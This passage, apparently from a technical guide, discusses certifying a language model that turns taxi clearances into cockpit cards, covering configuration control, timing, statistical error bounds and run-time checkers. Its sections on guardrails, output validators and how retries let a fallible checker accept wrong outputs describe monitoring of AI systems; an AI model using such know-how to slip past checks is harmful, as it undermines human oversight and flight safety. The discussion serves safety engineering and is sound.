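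Tran's software can help produce such tests. It offers 68 kinds of edit and applies one at a time. The edits that don't need a language model give the same result on every run, so engineers can reuse them after each update. Engineers still have to review the edited clearances, because dropping a word could turn "hold short" into "hold". In Tran's evaluation, a language-model judge rated only 74% of word-level edits as preserving the meaning.

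### What to keep under configuration control

A language model adds several items to the usual list, because a change to any of them can alter its output even if the source code stays the same.

| Item | A change that could go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Weights | The supplier rounds them to fewer bits but keeps the model's name |
| Tokenizer, which splits text into tokens | A new version gives L a different token number |
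| Prompt and worked examples | An editor replaces the line breaks between examples with commas |
| Grammar | Someone reorders the fields of a schema, which permits the same data but changes the compiled grammar |
| Retrieval data, which software looks up and adds to the context | A revised manual page replaces the one used in testing |
| Decoding settings | An update restores the default temperature, token limit or batch size |
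| Libraries and drivers | A new version adds numbers in a different order |
| Hardware | A repair shop fits a different type of GPU |

The taxi card has no retrieval data, but a troubleshooting assistant would. The speech recogniser also belongs on the list, because an update could change the transcripts the model receives. Zhao and colleagues guarantee identical output only with the same weights, sampling settings, hardware, software and division of work between processors.

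For each file, the maker should record a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file's contents. The cockpit computer can recalculate the hashes at start-up and show no cards if any hash differs from the recorded one. The hardware needs controlled part numbers.

### Hosted models and local ones

A company that uses a vendor's online model controls only the prompt, its own data and the settings the vendor offers. A dated version name may fix the weights, but the company can't calculate their hash, and the vendor can still change the servers or their software. Zhao and colleagues cite research in which repeated runs of hosted models, with settings meant to remove randomness, produced gaps of up to 70% between the best and worst possible scores on a task.

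The customer could send the same test inputs every day and look for changes in the answers. This would catch a large change, but if an update altered one answer in 1,000, a set of 500 inputs would have about a 61% chance of missing it. Variation from batching would also cause false alarms. If the vendor retires the model, the customer has to repeat its tests on a replacement, on the vendor's schedule.

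If the taxi card's maker runs fixed weights on its own hardware, it decides when anything changes, but it also takes on work that a vendor would otherwise do, such as fixing security faults. Aircraft stay in service for decades, longer than GPU models do, so the maker should buy spare GPUs or plan to repeat its tests on new hardware. A hosted model may be acceptable for drafting the reviewed remarks on the ground, but the maker should use a local model for live clearances.

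### Response time and memory

R5 gives the card two seconds. The time the model needs is roughly

time = time to read the input + number of output tokens × time per token

The number of output tokens varies with the clearance, but the card's grammar and its 32-token limit cap it. The maker must limit the input too. Models that write out intermediate reasoning are poorly suited to this deadline. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, such a model's output length varied by thousands of tokens between hardware settings.

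Memory speed often determines the time per token, because the computer has to read nearly all the weights for each one. A hypothetical cockpit computer that reads 25 GB per second would need at least 80 milliseconds per token to run a 2 GB model with one billion weights. At that rate, 32 tokens would take 2.6 seconds, which is too slow. Rounding the weights from 16 bits to 4 would cut this to 0.64 seconds and leave time for speech recognition and checks.

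The model also stores intermediate results for every token in its context. Llama 3.1 8B stores 2,048 numbers per token in each of its 32 layers. At two bytes per number, that is about 131 kB per token, or 67 MB for a 512-token context. With a fixed limit on the context, the software can reserve all the memory it needs at start-up.

Published speeds are only a rough guide to what the cockpit computer will achieve. *Cloud to Edge* (2026) lists the device, accelerator, model, size, rounding and software among the things that differ between installations. *A Measurement Study of LLM Inference Trade-offs Across Edge Continuum Hardware* (Khatib, Symeonides and colleagues, 2026) found that models consistently ran slower on a server's CPU alone than on the alternatives. This is awkward for aviation, where engineers have far more experience certifying CPUs.

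For critical software, engineers try to establish a worst-case execution time, a limit that the code never exceeds. The model's fixed number of steps helps, but other programs may compete for the same memory, and a hot processor may slow down. Many developers instead measure how long the model takes to run. *Agentic Driving Coach* (2026) ran three sizes of Llama 3 model 300 times each on a workstation and used each model's slowest run as its deadline. The deadlines were 186, 250 and 613 milliseconds for the models with 1, 8 and 70 billion parameters. Even under unchanged conditions, a model's next run has a 1 in 301 chance of exceeding its deadline.

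If a separate timer, written in ordinary code, discards any taxi card that isn't ready in time, the maker has to prove only that the timer works, not that the model always finishes within a set time. However, a slow model would often leave the crew without a card. *Architectural Isolation as a Timing Safety Primitive for Edge AI Medical Devices* (2026) treats stable output and reliable timing as independent properties and proposes measuring them together before a device goes on sale. For the taxi card, the maker would measure both while the cockpit computer runs everything else it would run in flight.

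### Which changes need which tests

The maker can sort changes by how they could affect the model's output.

| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Code that the model's input and output never pass through, such as the display's brightness control | Conventional tests of that code |
| Anything meant to leave the model's calculations unchanged, such as a security fix or a spare GPU of the same type | A fixed set of clearances, with identical token scores required, and the timing tests |
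| Libraries, GPU type, number format, batch size or caching | All tests of R1 to R8, the paired tests of small input changes, and the timing tests |
| Grammar or tokenizer | The tests in the row above and the check of every entry in the grammar's token table |
| Weights, prompt, worked examples or speech recogniser | All tests of R1 to R8 on fresh clearances, the paired tests, and the timing tests |
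| A new airport, accent or type of instruction | A review of the hazards, requirements and operational design domain, then all the tests |

If a change fits more than one row, the stricter row applies. If a supposedly harmless change alters even one token score, the maker should treat it as a change to the libraries or hardware. Comparing scores is better than comparing cards because a shift in the scores can reveal a problem before any text in the test set changes.

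When the cards do differ, engineers should compare the old and new versions card by card. An update that corrects 50 cards and breaks 50 others leaves the error rate unchanged, but the 50 new errors might all involve centre runways. If the new version gives a wrong runway where the old one gave the right one, engineers should block the release, even if the total score has improved.

After retraining, the maker needs recordings of new clearances to estimate the error rate, because engineers tend to fix the errors that their existing test set reveals. After several rounds, the model may do well on that set but no better on real traffic. The number of recordings needed depends on the error rate the maker wants to demonstrate. The old set is still useful for finding errors that have returned. The maker could agree on these categories with EASA in advance, using a change plan like those the FDA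 accepts.

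## Measuring how often the output breaks its requirements

The number of recordings the maker needs depends on the error rate it wants to demonstrate. A useful result would be an upper limit on the error rate for clearances like those the card will handle in service, such as "no more than one wrong card in 100,000, with 95% confidence". Most published scores for language models don't include such a limit.

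### What a knowledge quiz leaves unmeasured

A supplier might cite its model's score on Pre-Flight, the 300-question aviation quiz, as evidence. GPT-5.5 has the leading score, 82.7%, with a standard error of 2.2 points. Its 95% confidence interval, about 78% to 87%, includes GPT-5's score of 80.3%. Guessing raises the scores because each question has only four or five options. A model that knew 77% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would, on average, score about the same as GPT-5.5.

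The measured failure rate also depends on the subjects tested. Brooker and Hughes found that a group of 31 models had an average failure rate of 53% on US regulations, more than twice the rate on ground operations. They suspect that the answer key for regulations still contains errors.

The quiz doesn't test any of the card's eight requirements, such as extracting a runway from a transcript, refusing a crossing clearance, keeping a remark calm, or changing only the taxiway names when the crew switches to full text. Brooker and Hughes ran the quiz once per model, so the scores don't show whether a second run would give the same answers. They exclude safety-critical functions from the quiz's scope and warn that high accuracy doesn't mean a model is fit for deployment. The maker could still use the quiz to rule out a very weak model, such as ALLaM 2 7B, which scored 25.3%, about the same as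 guessing.

### Designing the test

The maker needs two sets of recordings. One is a traffic sample, drawn at random from normal operations, which it uses to estimate how often the card will be wrong. The other is a challenge set of rare and dangerous cases, which helps engineers find errors.

Mixing the two sets would distort the error rate. Suppose 100 of 1,000 test clearances contain a self-correction by the controller, and the system gets ten of those wrong and everything else right. The test error rate is 1%. If only 1% of real clearances contain a self-correction, the error rate in service would be about 0.1%.

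The traffic sample should represent the operational design domain. The maker would choose recording times at random across day and night, quiet and busy periods, and different weather and controllers. The sample should include transmissions that ought to produce no card, since producing a card for another aircraft's clearance is also a failure.

In a study published in May 2026, Chang and colleagues started with a week of recordings from three ground-control frequencies at Singapore's Changi Airport. For the test, they used a continuous stretch of heavy traffic, about 1.2 hours with 1,000 transmissions. This preserves the natural order of the exchanges, but a single busy period provides little evidence about a foggy night or a controller who was off duty at the time.

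The maker can start the challenge set from its list of hazards. Controllers could record scripted clearances with clipped runway letters, similar callsigns, self-corrections, forbidden crossings and two people transmitting at once. Engineers can then combine problems, for example by adding heavy static to a self-correction. In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang and colleagues used such a set, with 100 examples of each of ten types, to test whether models could judge pilots' readbacks. They warn against using it to estimate how often such errors occur in live traffic.

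The correct answers need checking as well. If labellers make one mistake in 1,000, a test of 1.2 million clearances will contain about 1,200 wrong labels, far more than the number of wrong cards the maker could tolerate. Reviewing every mismatch between a card and its label won't reveal cases where both are wrong in the same way, so two labellers should listen to each recording separately, without seeing the transcript or the card. Another useful check is to look for questions on which nearly all the models disagree with the answer key in the same way, which helped Brooker and Hughes find the two errors they corrected.

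The maker must also decide before the test how to count missing cards. A withheld card isn't wrong, so a system that never displayed anything would have no wrong cards. The results should therefore include the share of valid clearances that produced a card on time.

### Scoring errors by consequence

In the Changi study, each transmission has one of nine action types, and each action has a list of critical slots. The score for a transmission is

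score = r × (Σ wₛmₛ) / (Σ wₛ)

Here wₛ is the importance weight of slot s, taken from the Beijing controllers' ratings, and mₛ is 1 if the model got the slot right and 0 if it didn't. The factor r is 1 if the model identified the action correctly. If not, r is 0 for a high-risk action, 0.4 for a medium-risk one and 0.8 for a low-risk one.

Suppose the controller says "Norfield 412, give way to the tug on your left." Giving way is a high-risk action with two critical slots, the callsign (weight 1.00) and the vehicle (0.65). The strict score is 1 only if the action and every critical slot are right.

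| What the model gets wrong | Risk score | Strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| The vehicle | 1.00 / 1.65 = 0.61 | 0 |
| The callsign | 0.65 / 1.65 = 0.39 | 0 |
| The action, which it labels as TAXI | 0 | 0 |

The taxi card would reject this instruction. A hold-short instruction would be a closer example, but the study does not report a weight for "boundary", the slot for the stopping point.

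An instruction that doesn't tell the crew which vehicle to give way to is unsafe, even if its weighted score is 61%. The weighted score can help engineers compare prototypes, but the strict score is a better basis for accepting a system. For the taxi card, the maker should also count wrong runways, missing hold-short limits and wrong taxiways separately, since their effects may fall into different severity classes.

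In *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, Chang and colleagues use a geometric average to stop minor successes from hiding a serious error:

score = exp[(Σ wₛ ln(0.00001 + mₛ)) / (Σ wₛ)]

With the Changi weights, missing the tug would reduce this score to about 0.01 instead of 0.61. The researchers compared both kinds of score with controllers' ratings of 200 outputs. The correlation was 0.68 for the geometric score, 0.59 for the ordinary weighted average and 0.44 for a conventional accuracy measure that ignores consequences. Even the geometric score leaves more than half of the variation in the ratings unexplained.

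### What the Changi study found

The researchers gave eleven models the text of each transmission, a list of permitted labels and an output template. They didn't fine-tune any of the models or show them worked examples. These are the scores of six of the models on clean, human-checked transcripts:

| Model | Average risk score | Average strict score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.69 | 0.25 |
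| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.69 | 0.26 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.68 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.45 | 0.16 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.40 | 0.09 |

GPT-5.1 had the best strict score, but it still got the action or at least one critical slot wrong in 58% of transmissions. Gemini 3 Flash had a slightly higher risk score but got far fewer transmissions completely right. A developer choosing between the two would therefore pick a different model depending on which score they used.

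The errors were concentrated in some of the most important slots. The leading models often identified callsigns, controllers and frequencies with more than 94% accuracy, while several Qwen models got fewer than 20% of runways right. The runway figures are less precise because the data has only 68 runway labels.

Speech recognition made the results much worse. Chang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini, one of the weaker models, transcripts from five general-purpose recognisers. Its risk score fell from 0.45 to between 0.01 and 0.07, and its strict score fell from 0.16 to a value that rounds to zero. With four of the five recognisers, the model identified the type of action about as well as before, so most of the loss came from the slots. Some of that loss may reflect formatting rather than misrecognised words. If a recogniser writes "27L" where the correct answer is "two seven left", a word-by-word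 comparison counts an error unless the testers convert both to the same form.

These results aren't estimates for the taxi card, whose maker would fine-tune both the recogniser and the model on fewer actions. The models are also older than today's. *Beyond Semantic Accuracy*, from August 2026, tests eight models, including GPT-5.4, on 500 US and European transmissions. GPT-5.4 had the best strict score without extra help, 0.442. A fuller prompt with rules and examples raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 0.414 to 0.614. The transmissions and scoring differ from those in the Changi study, so comparing the two sets of results wouldn't measure progress between the models.

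The gains from fine-tuning matter more for the taxi card because it needs a small model. Fine-tuning raised Llama 3.1 8B's strict score from 0.032 to 0.600, and a four-billion-parameter model reached 0.538. The training method gave extra weight to errors in critical slots, and with it Qwen3-8B scored 0.584, compared with 0.396 after ordinary fine-tuning. The best of these systems still made at least one error in more than a third of transmissions.

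### Checking an automated judge

R7, on the tone of the remark, is the only requirement that needs human judgement. A language model could grade remarks faster than people can, but the maker would need to measure the grader's errors.

The readback test in *Beyond Semantic Accuracy* shows why a single accuracy figure isn't enough. Models had to decide whether a pilot's readback preserved the instruction and, if not, how serious the error was. Seven of the ten types of readback contained an error, so a model that rejected every readback would have been right 70% of the time. The six models tested scored between 71% and 79% without fine-tuning or extra prompting.

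GPT-4o mini and Qwen-Plus were almost equally accurate, at 79% and 78%, but GPT-4o mini rated the risk too low in 46% of cases, compared with 5% for Qwen-Plus. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of three small models to 93–95%, though they underestimated the risk in 6–8% of cases. Models were also worse at detecting a missing condition than an incorrect value. In a taxi clearance, the missing condition might be the instruction to stop.

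The maker should therefore measure how many bad remarks the grader catches and how many good ones it rejects. Suppose one remark in 1,000 is bad, and the grader catches 90% of bad remarks but wrongly rejects 1% of good ones. In 100,000 remarks, it would correctly reject 90 and wrongly reject 999. The measured failure rate would be about 1.1%, eleven times the true rate, even though the grader missed ten bad remarks.

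Controllers and pilots can review the rejected remarks and remove the false alarms. The maker can find out what the grader misses by mixing known bad remarks, unlabeled, into the test. These should include several examples of each kind of error, because a grader that catches 90% of bad remarks overall might still miss every one that implies false certainty.

The human judges should rate the remarks before seeing the grader's answers, unlike the expert in the air traffic control experiment by Ghazanfari and colleagues. The maker should repeat the check whenever the grader, its prompt or the style of the remarks changes.

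### What a clean test shows

If a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A higher failure rate would produce such a clean result less than 5% of the time. The table also gives the labelling time, assuming one person spends 30 seconds on each clearance.

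| Failure rate to rule out | Clean trials needed | Labelling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 25 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 2,500 hours |
| 1 in 400,000 | 1.2 million | 10,000 hours |
| 1 in 40 million | 120 million | 1 million hours |

For 10,000 clearances without an error, the exact calculation gives an upper limit of 0.03%. This is far below the 1.2 percentage points from the earlier learning-theory formula, which has to work for any number of errors.

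If the test produces x failures, the upper limit is the value of p that solves

Σ C(n, k) pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05, with k running from 0 to x

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from n. For large tests, one failure raises the limit from about 3/n to 4.7/n, and two raise it to 6.3/n. One wrong card in 300,000 therefore raises the limit from one in 100,000 to about one in 63,000.

This is one side of the Clopper–Pearson interval. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses the two-sided version, which splits the 5% equally between a lower and an upper limit. With no failures, its upper limit is about 3.7/n, so the maker would need about 370,000 trials without a failure to rule out a rate of one in 100,000. An assessor comparing two claims should check which version each uses.

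The maker must set the number of trials in advance, because stopping as soon as the result looks good invalidates the limit. The count also restarts if engineers correct an error during the test.

A system that only just meets the target will usually fail such a test. If its true failure rate is one in 100,000, it has only a 5% chance of completing 300,000 trials without a failure, compared with 74% if the rate is one in a million. To have a good chance of passing, the maker needs either a system with a failure rate about a tenth of the target or a longer test that allows some failures.

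### Converting between messages, flights and hours

For small probabilities, the conversion is a simple multiplication:

failures per flight = failures per message × messages per flight

failures per hour = failures per message × messages per hour

If each flight uses four cards, an upper limit of one wrong card in 100,000 becomes an upper limit of four wrong cards in 100,000 flights. The allowance for a major failure condition is one in 100,000 flights, so the maker needs 1.2 million clean trials rather than 300,000.

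Dividing by flight hours would make the error rate look lower on longer flights. On a ten-hour flight, the same four cards average 0.4 an hour, so a limit of one error in 100,000 cards becomes four errors in a million hours. This appears to meet a target of one error in 100,000 hours, even though each taxi is as risky as before. The FAA's per-flight rule prevents this distortion.

The hourly conversion is appropriate for a function that works throughout the flight. If a troubleshooting assistant wrote 30 messages an hour and a wrong one could cause a major failure condition, it would be allowed one wrong message in three million. Ruling out a higher rate would take about nine million trials without an error.

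### Targets that testing cannot reach

The trial flights with hidden output could supply many of the clearances. An airline that collected 2,000 cards a day would have 1.2 million in 600 days, which would be expensive but possible. At that rate, the 120 million clean trials needed for a hazardous condition would take 164 years.

The target rate for a catastrophic condition is one per billion flight hours. Ruling out a higher rate by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand test systems running continuously would still need more than three centuries.

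This problem is much older than language models. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli conclude that statistical methods would require an infeasible amount of testing. They find that reliability growth models, which estimate future reliability from how failures become rarer as engineers correct faults, also require too much testing. Having two teams write separate versions of the software doesn't solve the problem either. Multiplying the versions' failure rates is valid only if they fail independently, and experiments can't establish that at the low failure rates life-critical systems require.

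Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also considered other kinds of evidence, including good engineering practice. Combining this evidence with test results can support a stronger claim than testing alone, but they found that it still falls short of the most extreme targets. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the industrial standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at its strictest safety level, but also states that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

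Using a different formula can't avoid the problem. Levy and Perl suggest Hoeffding's inequality, the basis of the learning-theory formula, for planning a test against a target failure rate of one in a billion with 99% confidence. If no trials failed, the exact binomial calculation would require 4.6 billion trials, while Hoeffding's inequality would require about 2.3 billion billion.

### When trials depend on one another

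These sample sizes assume independent trials. If the model always gives the same output for the same transcript, running 1,000 transcripts 300 times each provides 1,000 independent trials, not 300,000. Edited copies of a recording add less information than new recordings, because they share the same voice and wording.

One airport may have only a few dozen ground controllers. Suppose the maker collects 6,000 clearances from each of 50 controllers and finds no errors in the 300,000 trials. If errors depend mainly on the speaker's accent, the maker has tested only 50 accents. The exact limit for 50 trials without an error is 5.8%, so up to about one future controller in 17 might have an accent that causes frequent errors.

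In practice, clearances from the same controller are partly independent. Statisticians often estimate the equivalent number of independent trials with

equivalent trials = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here m is the number of clearances per controller and ρ is the correlation between errors on clearances from the same controller. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the 300,000 trials equivalent to about 4,900 independent ones, which raises the upper limit from one in 100,000 to about one in 1,600. The formula is approximate, and the maker can't estimate the correlation from a test without failures. It would have to justify its estimate with earlier data, or collect fewer clearances from each of many more controllers.

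### When the traffic changes

The overall failure rate also depends on how often each kind of clearance occurs. Levy and Perl illustrate this with a braking camera whose problems include glare, lens scratches and sensor noise. They multiply the failure rate in each condition by that condition's share of use, then add the results:

overall rate = Σ (share of use × failure rate)

The same calculation for the taxi card might use these invented figures:

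| Kind of clearance | Failure rate | Share in the test period | Share during construction work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and ordinary | 1 in 1,000,000 | 95% | 91% |
| Noisy | 1 in 100,000 | 4% | 4% |
| Self-correction | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 5% |
| Overall | | 1 in 426,000 | 1 in 158,000 |

The card meets the major allowance of one in 400,000 during the test period. When closed taxiways cause controllers to correct themselves more often, it misses the allowance by a wide margin, even though the model and its failure rate on each kind of clearance are unchanged. A single limit from the traffic sample would not show this.

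Separate limits let the maker recalculate the overall rate for a new mix, but they take more testing. If each of the three limits has 95% confidence, the confidence that all three hold may be as low as 85%. To keep the joint confidence at 95%, the maker could set each limit at 98.3% confidence, which raises the number of failure-free trials needed for a limit of p from about 3/p to 4.1/p. The maker should also monitor the mix in service and must still test any new kind of clearance, because the calculation has no failure rate for it.

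### Exact lower bounds for a fixed prompt

Some researchers use the model's own probabilities to derive mathematical guarantees about its output. For example, Nazeri and colleagues bound the probability that a model sampling its tokens at random will produce a bad output for one fixed prompt.

The possible outputs can be treated as a tree in which each branch adds a token. The probability of reaching any point is the product of the token probabilities on the path to it. If a model reaches HOLD SHORT 27 with probability 0.9 and then writes R with probability 0.117, at least 10.5% of its outputs will name the wrong runway, whatever the rest of the tree contains. Adding the probabilities of separate bad branches gives a lower bound on the total probability of a bad output.

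The tree is too large to search completely, so the researchers expand the branches that look both probable and likely to lead to a bad output. To find these branches, they compare the model's activations on good and bad answers, much as engineers do to build a steering vector. A poor comparison can make the search miss failures, but it can't make the bound too high.

In one test, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens produced no failures, which gave an interval of 0 to 4.9% for the failure rate. With the same budget, the tree search proved that the rate was at least 0.00006%, so the true rate could be anywhere between 0.00006% and 4.9%. A lower bound proves that failure is possible, and a high one would be a good reason to reject a model. Failures could still be common when the bound is low, because the true rate may be much higher.

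An outside check, which the researchers call an oracle, determines what counts as a failure. It may be a list of forbidden words, another model or a person. The method assumes that an output remains bad once part of it is bad. A wrong runway fits this assumption, but a missing hold-short limit doesn't, because the model might still add it later. The check can therefore report an omission only once the card is complete.

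The taxi card's grammar permits only 673,687 outputs, so for a given transcript the maker could calculate the probability of each one and add up the probabilities of the wrong ones to get the exact probability of a wrong card. If the decoder always takes the most probable token, the maker only needs to check whether the resulting card is right. Both results apply only to that transcript.

### Domain certification

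In *Shh, don't say that! Domain Certification in LLMs*, Emde, Paren and colleagues (2025) address a different failure, in which a model with a narrow job produces text on an unrelated subject. Their method, VALID, gives an upper bound on the probability of such output, even for prompts designed to provoke it. They report tight bounds with little effect on refusals in tests on several data sets.

The developer decides what belongs to the domain. For a maintenance assistant that writes free text, this could support a claim that the model won't give medical or legal advice. It would add little for the taxi card, whose grammar already keeps the output within its domain.

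### Conformal methods

Conformal methods use calibration examples to set limits for future cases. They assume the old and new examples are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information and a future clearance could equally well have appeared in the calibration set. Construction work that changes the traffic breaks this assumption.

*C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) applies the idea to harmful text. A separate guardrail model gives each output a risk score from 0 to 1, and the method calculates an upper limit on the average score for prompts like those in the calibration set. The guardrail is also used during generation, where it can make the model go back and rewrite a risky passage.

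The limit is the smaller of two formulas. If every calibration output has a risk score of zero, the smaller one reduces to 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence, the same as for a test with no failures. The certificate therefore needs as many examples as that test to support a very low limit.

Kang and colleagues tested the method on two sets of harmful requests, with added text designed to defeat the model's safeguards. In one experiment, they set the permitted risk at 0.10, and the average scores were below that in every configuration. This is a useful result for a chatbot, but one in ten is 40,000 times the taxi card's limit for a major failure condition. Even the faster version took nearly five seconds to check and rewrite each output, while the card's limit is two seconds.

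The score depends on which risks the guardrail is built to detect. One built to detect violence or hate would probably score both HOLD SHORT 27L and HOLD SHORT 27R near zero. The maker could train a guardrail to compare each card with its transcript, but before relying on its scores, the maker would have to measure its errors in the same way as the remark grader's. An average score is also ambiguous, since 0.01 could mean one certain failure in 100 outputs or a slight doubt about every output.

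### Choosing a bound for the taxi card

Another option is the robustness tool that Levy and Perl recommend, which estimates how often small random changes to an input make the model fail. In a test with random spelling errors, its estimates came within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, but an error of that size is 680 times the card's allowance.

| Method | What it bounds | Inputs it covers | Who or what decides that an output has failed |
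|---|---|---|---|
| Clean test with a binomial limit | The failure rate, from above | Clearances like those in the traffic sample | The maker's labellers |
| Nazeri and colleagues | The probability of a bad output, from below | One fixed prompt | A word list, a model or a person |
| Emde and colleagues | The probability of leaving the domain, from above | Prompts that include deliberate attacks | The developer's definition of the domain |
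| Kang and colleagues | The average risk score, from above | Prompts like those in the calibration set | A guardrail model |
| Levy and Perl | The failure rate under small random changes, from above | Variations on sampled inputs | A limit and a set of permitted changes fixed by an authority |

For the taxi card, the binomial limit is the most useful because it applies to the failure that matters, a card that differs from what the controller said. The maker could realistically aim to run 1.2 million clearances through the complete system, from radio audio to display, without an error. That would support a claim at the major level if the trials were close enough to independent. If the authority classed a wrong runway as hazardous, testing the model alone could not support the claim.

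## Checking outputs in operation and falling back safely

Tests before approval might show that wrong taxi cards are rare enough for a major failure condition, but not for a hazardous one. Run-time assurance adds protection during each flight. An unassured function proposes an output, an assured checker accepts or rejects it, and a simple fallback takes over after a rejection. Here, the language model proposes the card and ordinary code checks it. If the code rejects the card, the crew sees a fixed notice to go back to the radio.

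### From the Simplex architecture to an aviation standard

The computer scientist Lui Sha described an early form of this arrangement, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. As *GURU* (2026) summarises it, a decision module switches from an unverified controller to a verified fallback whenever the system nears the edge of its safe range. According to *ADMITBench* (2026), a later version called Black-Box Simplex covers controllers whose internals are unavailable. A company that buys a language model similarly has little access to the model's internals.

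US Air Force F-16s already use run-time assurance to avoid flying into the ground. *Runtime Assurance of Aeronautical Products* (Brat and Pai, 2023), a set of recommendations for NASA, describes this system, in which the pilot is the unassured function. The system warns the pilot of an imminent impact and takes control if the pilot doesn't respond.

The standards organisation ASTM has turned the idea into a general design. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21, has five main parts:

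| Part | Job | Equivalent for the taxi card |
|---|---|---|
| Complex function | Produces the output without full assurance | The language model |
| Input manager | Checks incoming data and passes on only what the other parts can trust | Code that checks the aircraft's identity, its position and the map version |
| Safety monitor | Detects misbehaviour and chooses the source of the output | The run-time checker |
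| Switch | Passes on exactly one output | Code that displays either the card or a notice |
| Recovery function | Supplies a safe alternative | The stored notice, after which the crew works from the radio |

The standard protects a system only within its coverage, meaning the conditions in which a monitor can detect the problem and a recovery function can deal with it. For the taxi card, the recovery function is the radio, which works in most conditions, so coverage is limited mainly by what the monitor can detect. The standard also requires the monitor to use trusted data, and checking the transcript alone cannot rule out a recognition error.

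ASTM wrote the standard mainly for uncrewed aircraft, though it may also suit parts of crewed ones. It presents run-time assurance as an alternative to assuring the complex function during development. Brat and Pai disagree, and recommend keeping assurance obligations for the complex function even when a monitor checks it. Their position suits the taxi card better, because some wrong cards will pass every check. ASTM itself warns designers not to use run-time assurance to make up for a poor design.

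An FAA-sponsored report, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), assesses run-time assurance and contingency management (planning for when something goes wrong). It concludes that assurance frameworks and certification processes still need significant advances, so an applicant can't assume that adding a checker will satisfy the FAA.

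### Checking one taxi card

*Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility* (2026) distinguishes validators, which check an output before anyone uses it, from monitors, which watch the system during use and must switch to the fallback in time. The taxi card mainly needs a validator, because a pilot who has read 27R may act on it even if the card disappears a second later.

For Norfield 412's clearance to taxi via Alpha and Bravo and hold short of 27L, the checker would work through these steps:

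1. **Parse the card.** The checker splits the proposed card into slots and rejects an incomplete one, such as HOLD SHORT 27.
2. **Check the callsign.** It compares the callsign in the transcript with the aircraft's own, which comes from the flight plan and not from the model. If the clearance is for Norfield 421, the display stays blank.
3. **Compare the card with the transcript.** The taxiways, their order and the runway must match. A word such as "cross" produces the existing notice, NO CARD. USE RADIO CLEARANCE.
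4. **Check the route on the airport map.** The map lists which taxiways meet and which runways each one reaches. The route must start at the aircraft's position, Alpha must meet Bravo, and Bravo must reach 27L.
5. **Compare the card with the readback.** A second transcript, of the pilot's reply, must contain the same taxiways, runway and hold-short instruction.
6. **Show the result.** If every check passes, the card appears. If the card fails a check that has no notice of its own, the crew sees only CLEARANCE NOT CAPTURED.

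The fifth step conflicts with R5, which gives the system two seconds from the end of the controller's transmission. A pilot may need longer to read the clearance back. If the card appears first, the pilot may read it aloud, and the comparison will match even if the card is wrong. The two-second limit was a placeholder, so the maker should measure it from the end of the readback instead. The pilot would then answer from hearing alone, and the controller would have a chance to correct the readback. R5 already removes the card when the controller next calls.

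Comparing readbacks could cause many false alarms. *Formal, Executable and Explainable Runtime Monitoring of Spoken Air Traffic Control* (2026) cites a word error rate of about 15% for a speech recogniser fine-tuned for air traffic control. If each of five critical words had a 15% chance of error, 56% of correct readbacks would fail to match. The pilot's headset should give clearer audio than a radio recording, but the maker would have to measure how much this helps.

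The comparison can use the same matching rules as the test of R1, but the pilot must also repeat every element of the instruction, as in the readback examples by Chang and colleagues. If the pilot leaves out the runway, the checker cannot compare it and should withhold the card.

The fallback has to work when the model fails. The notice is fixed text in ordinary code, so it doesn't depend on the model. Brat and Pai recommend that the fallback keep working under conditions that disable the main function. If static has left the crew unsure of the clearance too, they can stop the aircraft and ask the controller to repeat it.

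### Why a rejected card shouldn't get a second try

A developer might let the model try again after a checker rejects its output. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes a system that retries or gives no answer when a response breaks a safety rule. Retrying makes sense for a chatbot, but each retry gives a fallible checker another chance to accept a wrong answer.

If a checker accepts each wrong proposal with probability α, and its mistakes are independent, the chance that it accepts at least one of k wrong proposals is

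1 − (1 − α)ᵏ

Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, calculate that a checker that accepts 5% of wrong proposals has a 40% chance of accepting at least one after ten wrong proposals, and a 92% chance after 50. This assumes that the checker's mistakes are independent, which they may not be in practice. If the checker would make the same decision about every proposal, retrying adds no risk.

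In their solution, the checker determines the full set of acceptable outputs before it receives a proposal. If that set contains nothing unsafe and the model has no other way to reach the display, the number of proposals doesn't matter. For a clear transcript, the taxi card's checker could often narrow the set to one card and display it itself, so the model would add little. The model is most useful for unusual phrasing, where simple rules may leave several acceptable cards. The system should therefore give the model only one attempt per transmission.

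### Errors that look right

The map check will reject a route from Alpha to Charlie if the two taxiways don't meet. But if Bravo leads to both 27L and 27R, either runway will pass. Several other errors can also pass every check that relies on the transcript and the map:

- The recogniser writes "Norfield 412" when the controller called Norfield 421, and the route happens to suit both aircraft.
- It replaces one taxiway with another that also connects.
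- The controller says "two seven right" but meant "two seven left".

The readback can reveal the first two if the pilots heard the transmission correctly, but not the third, because a correct readback repeats the controller's mistake.

Better software can't remove this limit when two different instructions produce the same evidence. Suppose static makes "left" and "right" indistinguishable, and the system shows 27L for 80% of the affected clearances in which the controller said "left". It will also show 27L for 80% of those in which the controller said "right", because its input is the same.

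Wan and colleagues prove a general version of this limit in their draft paper:

α + β + δ ≥ 1
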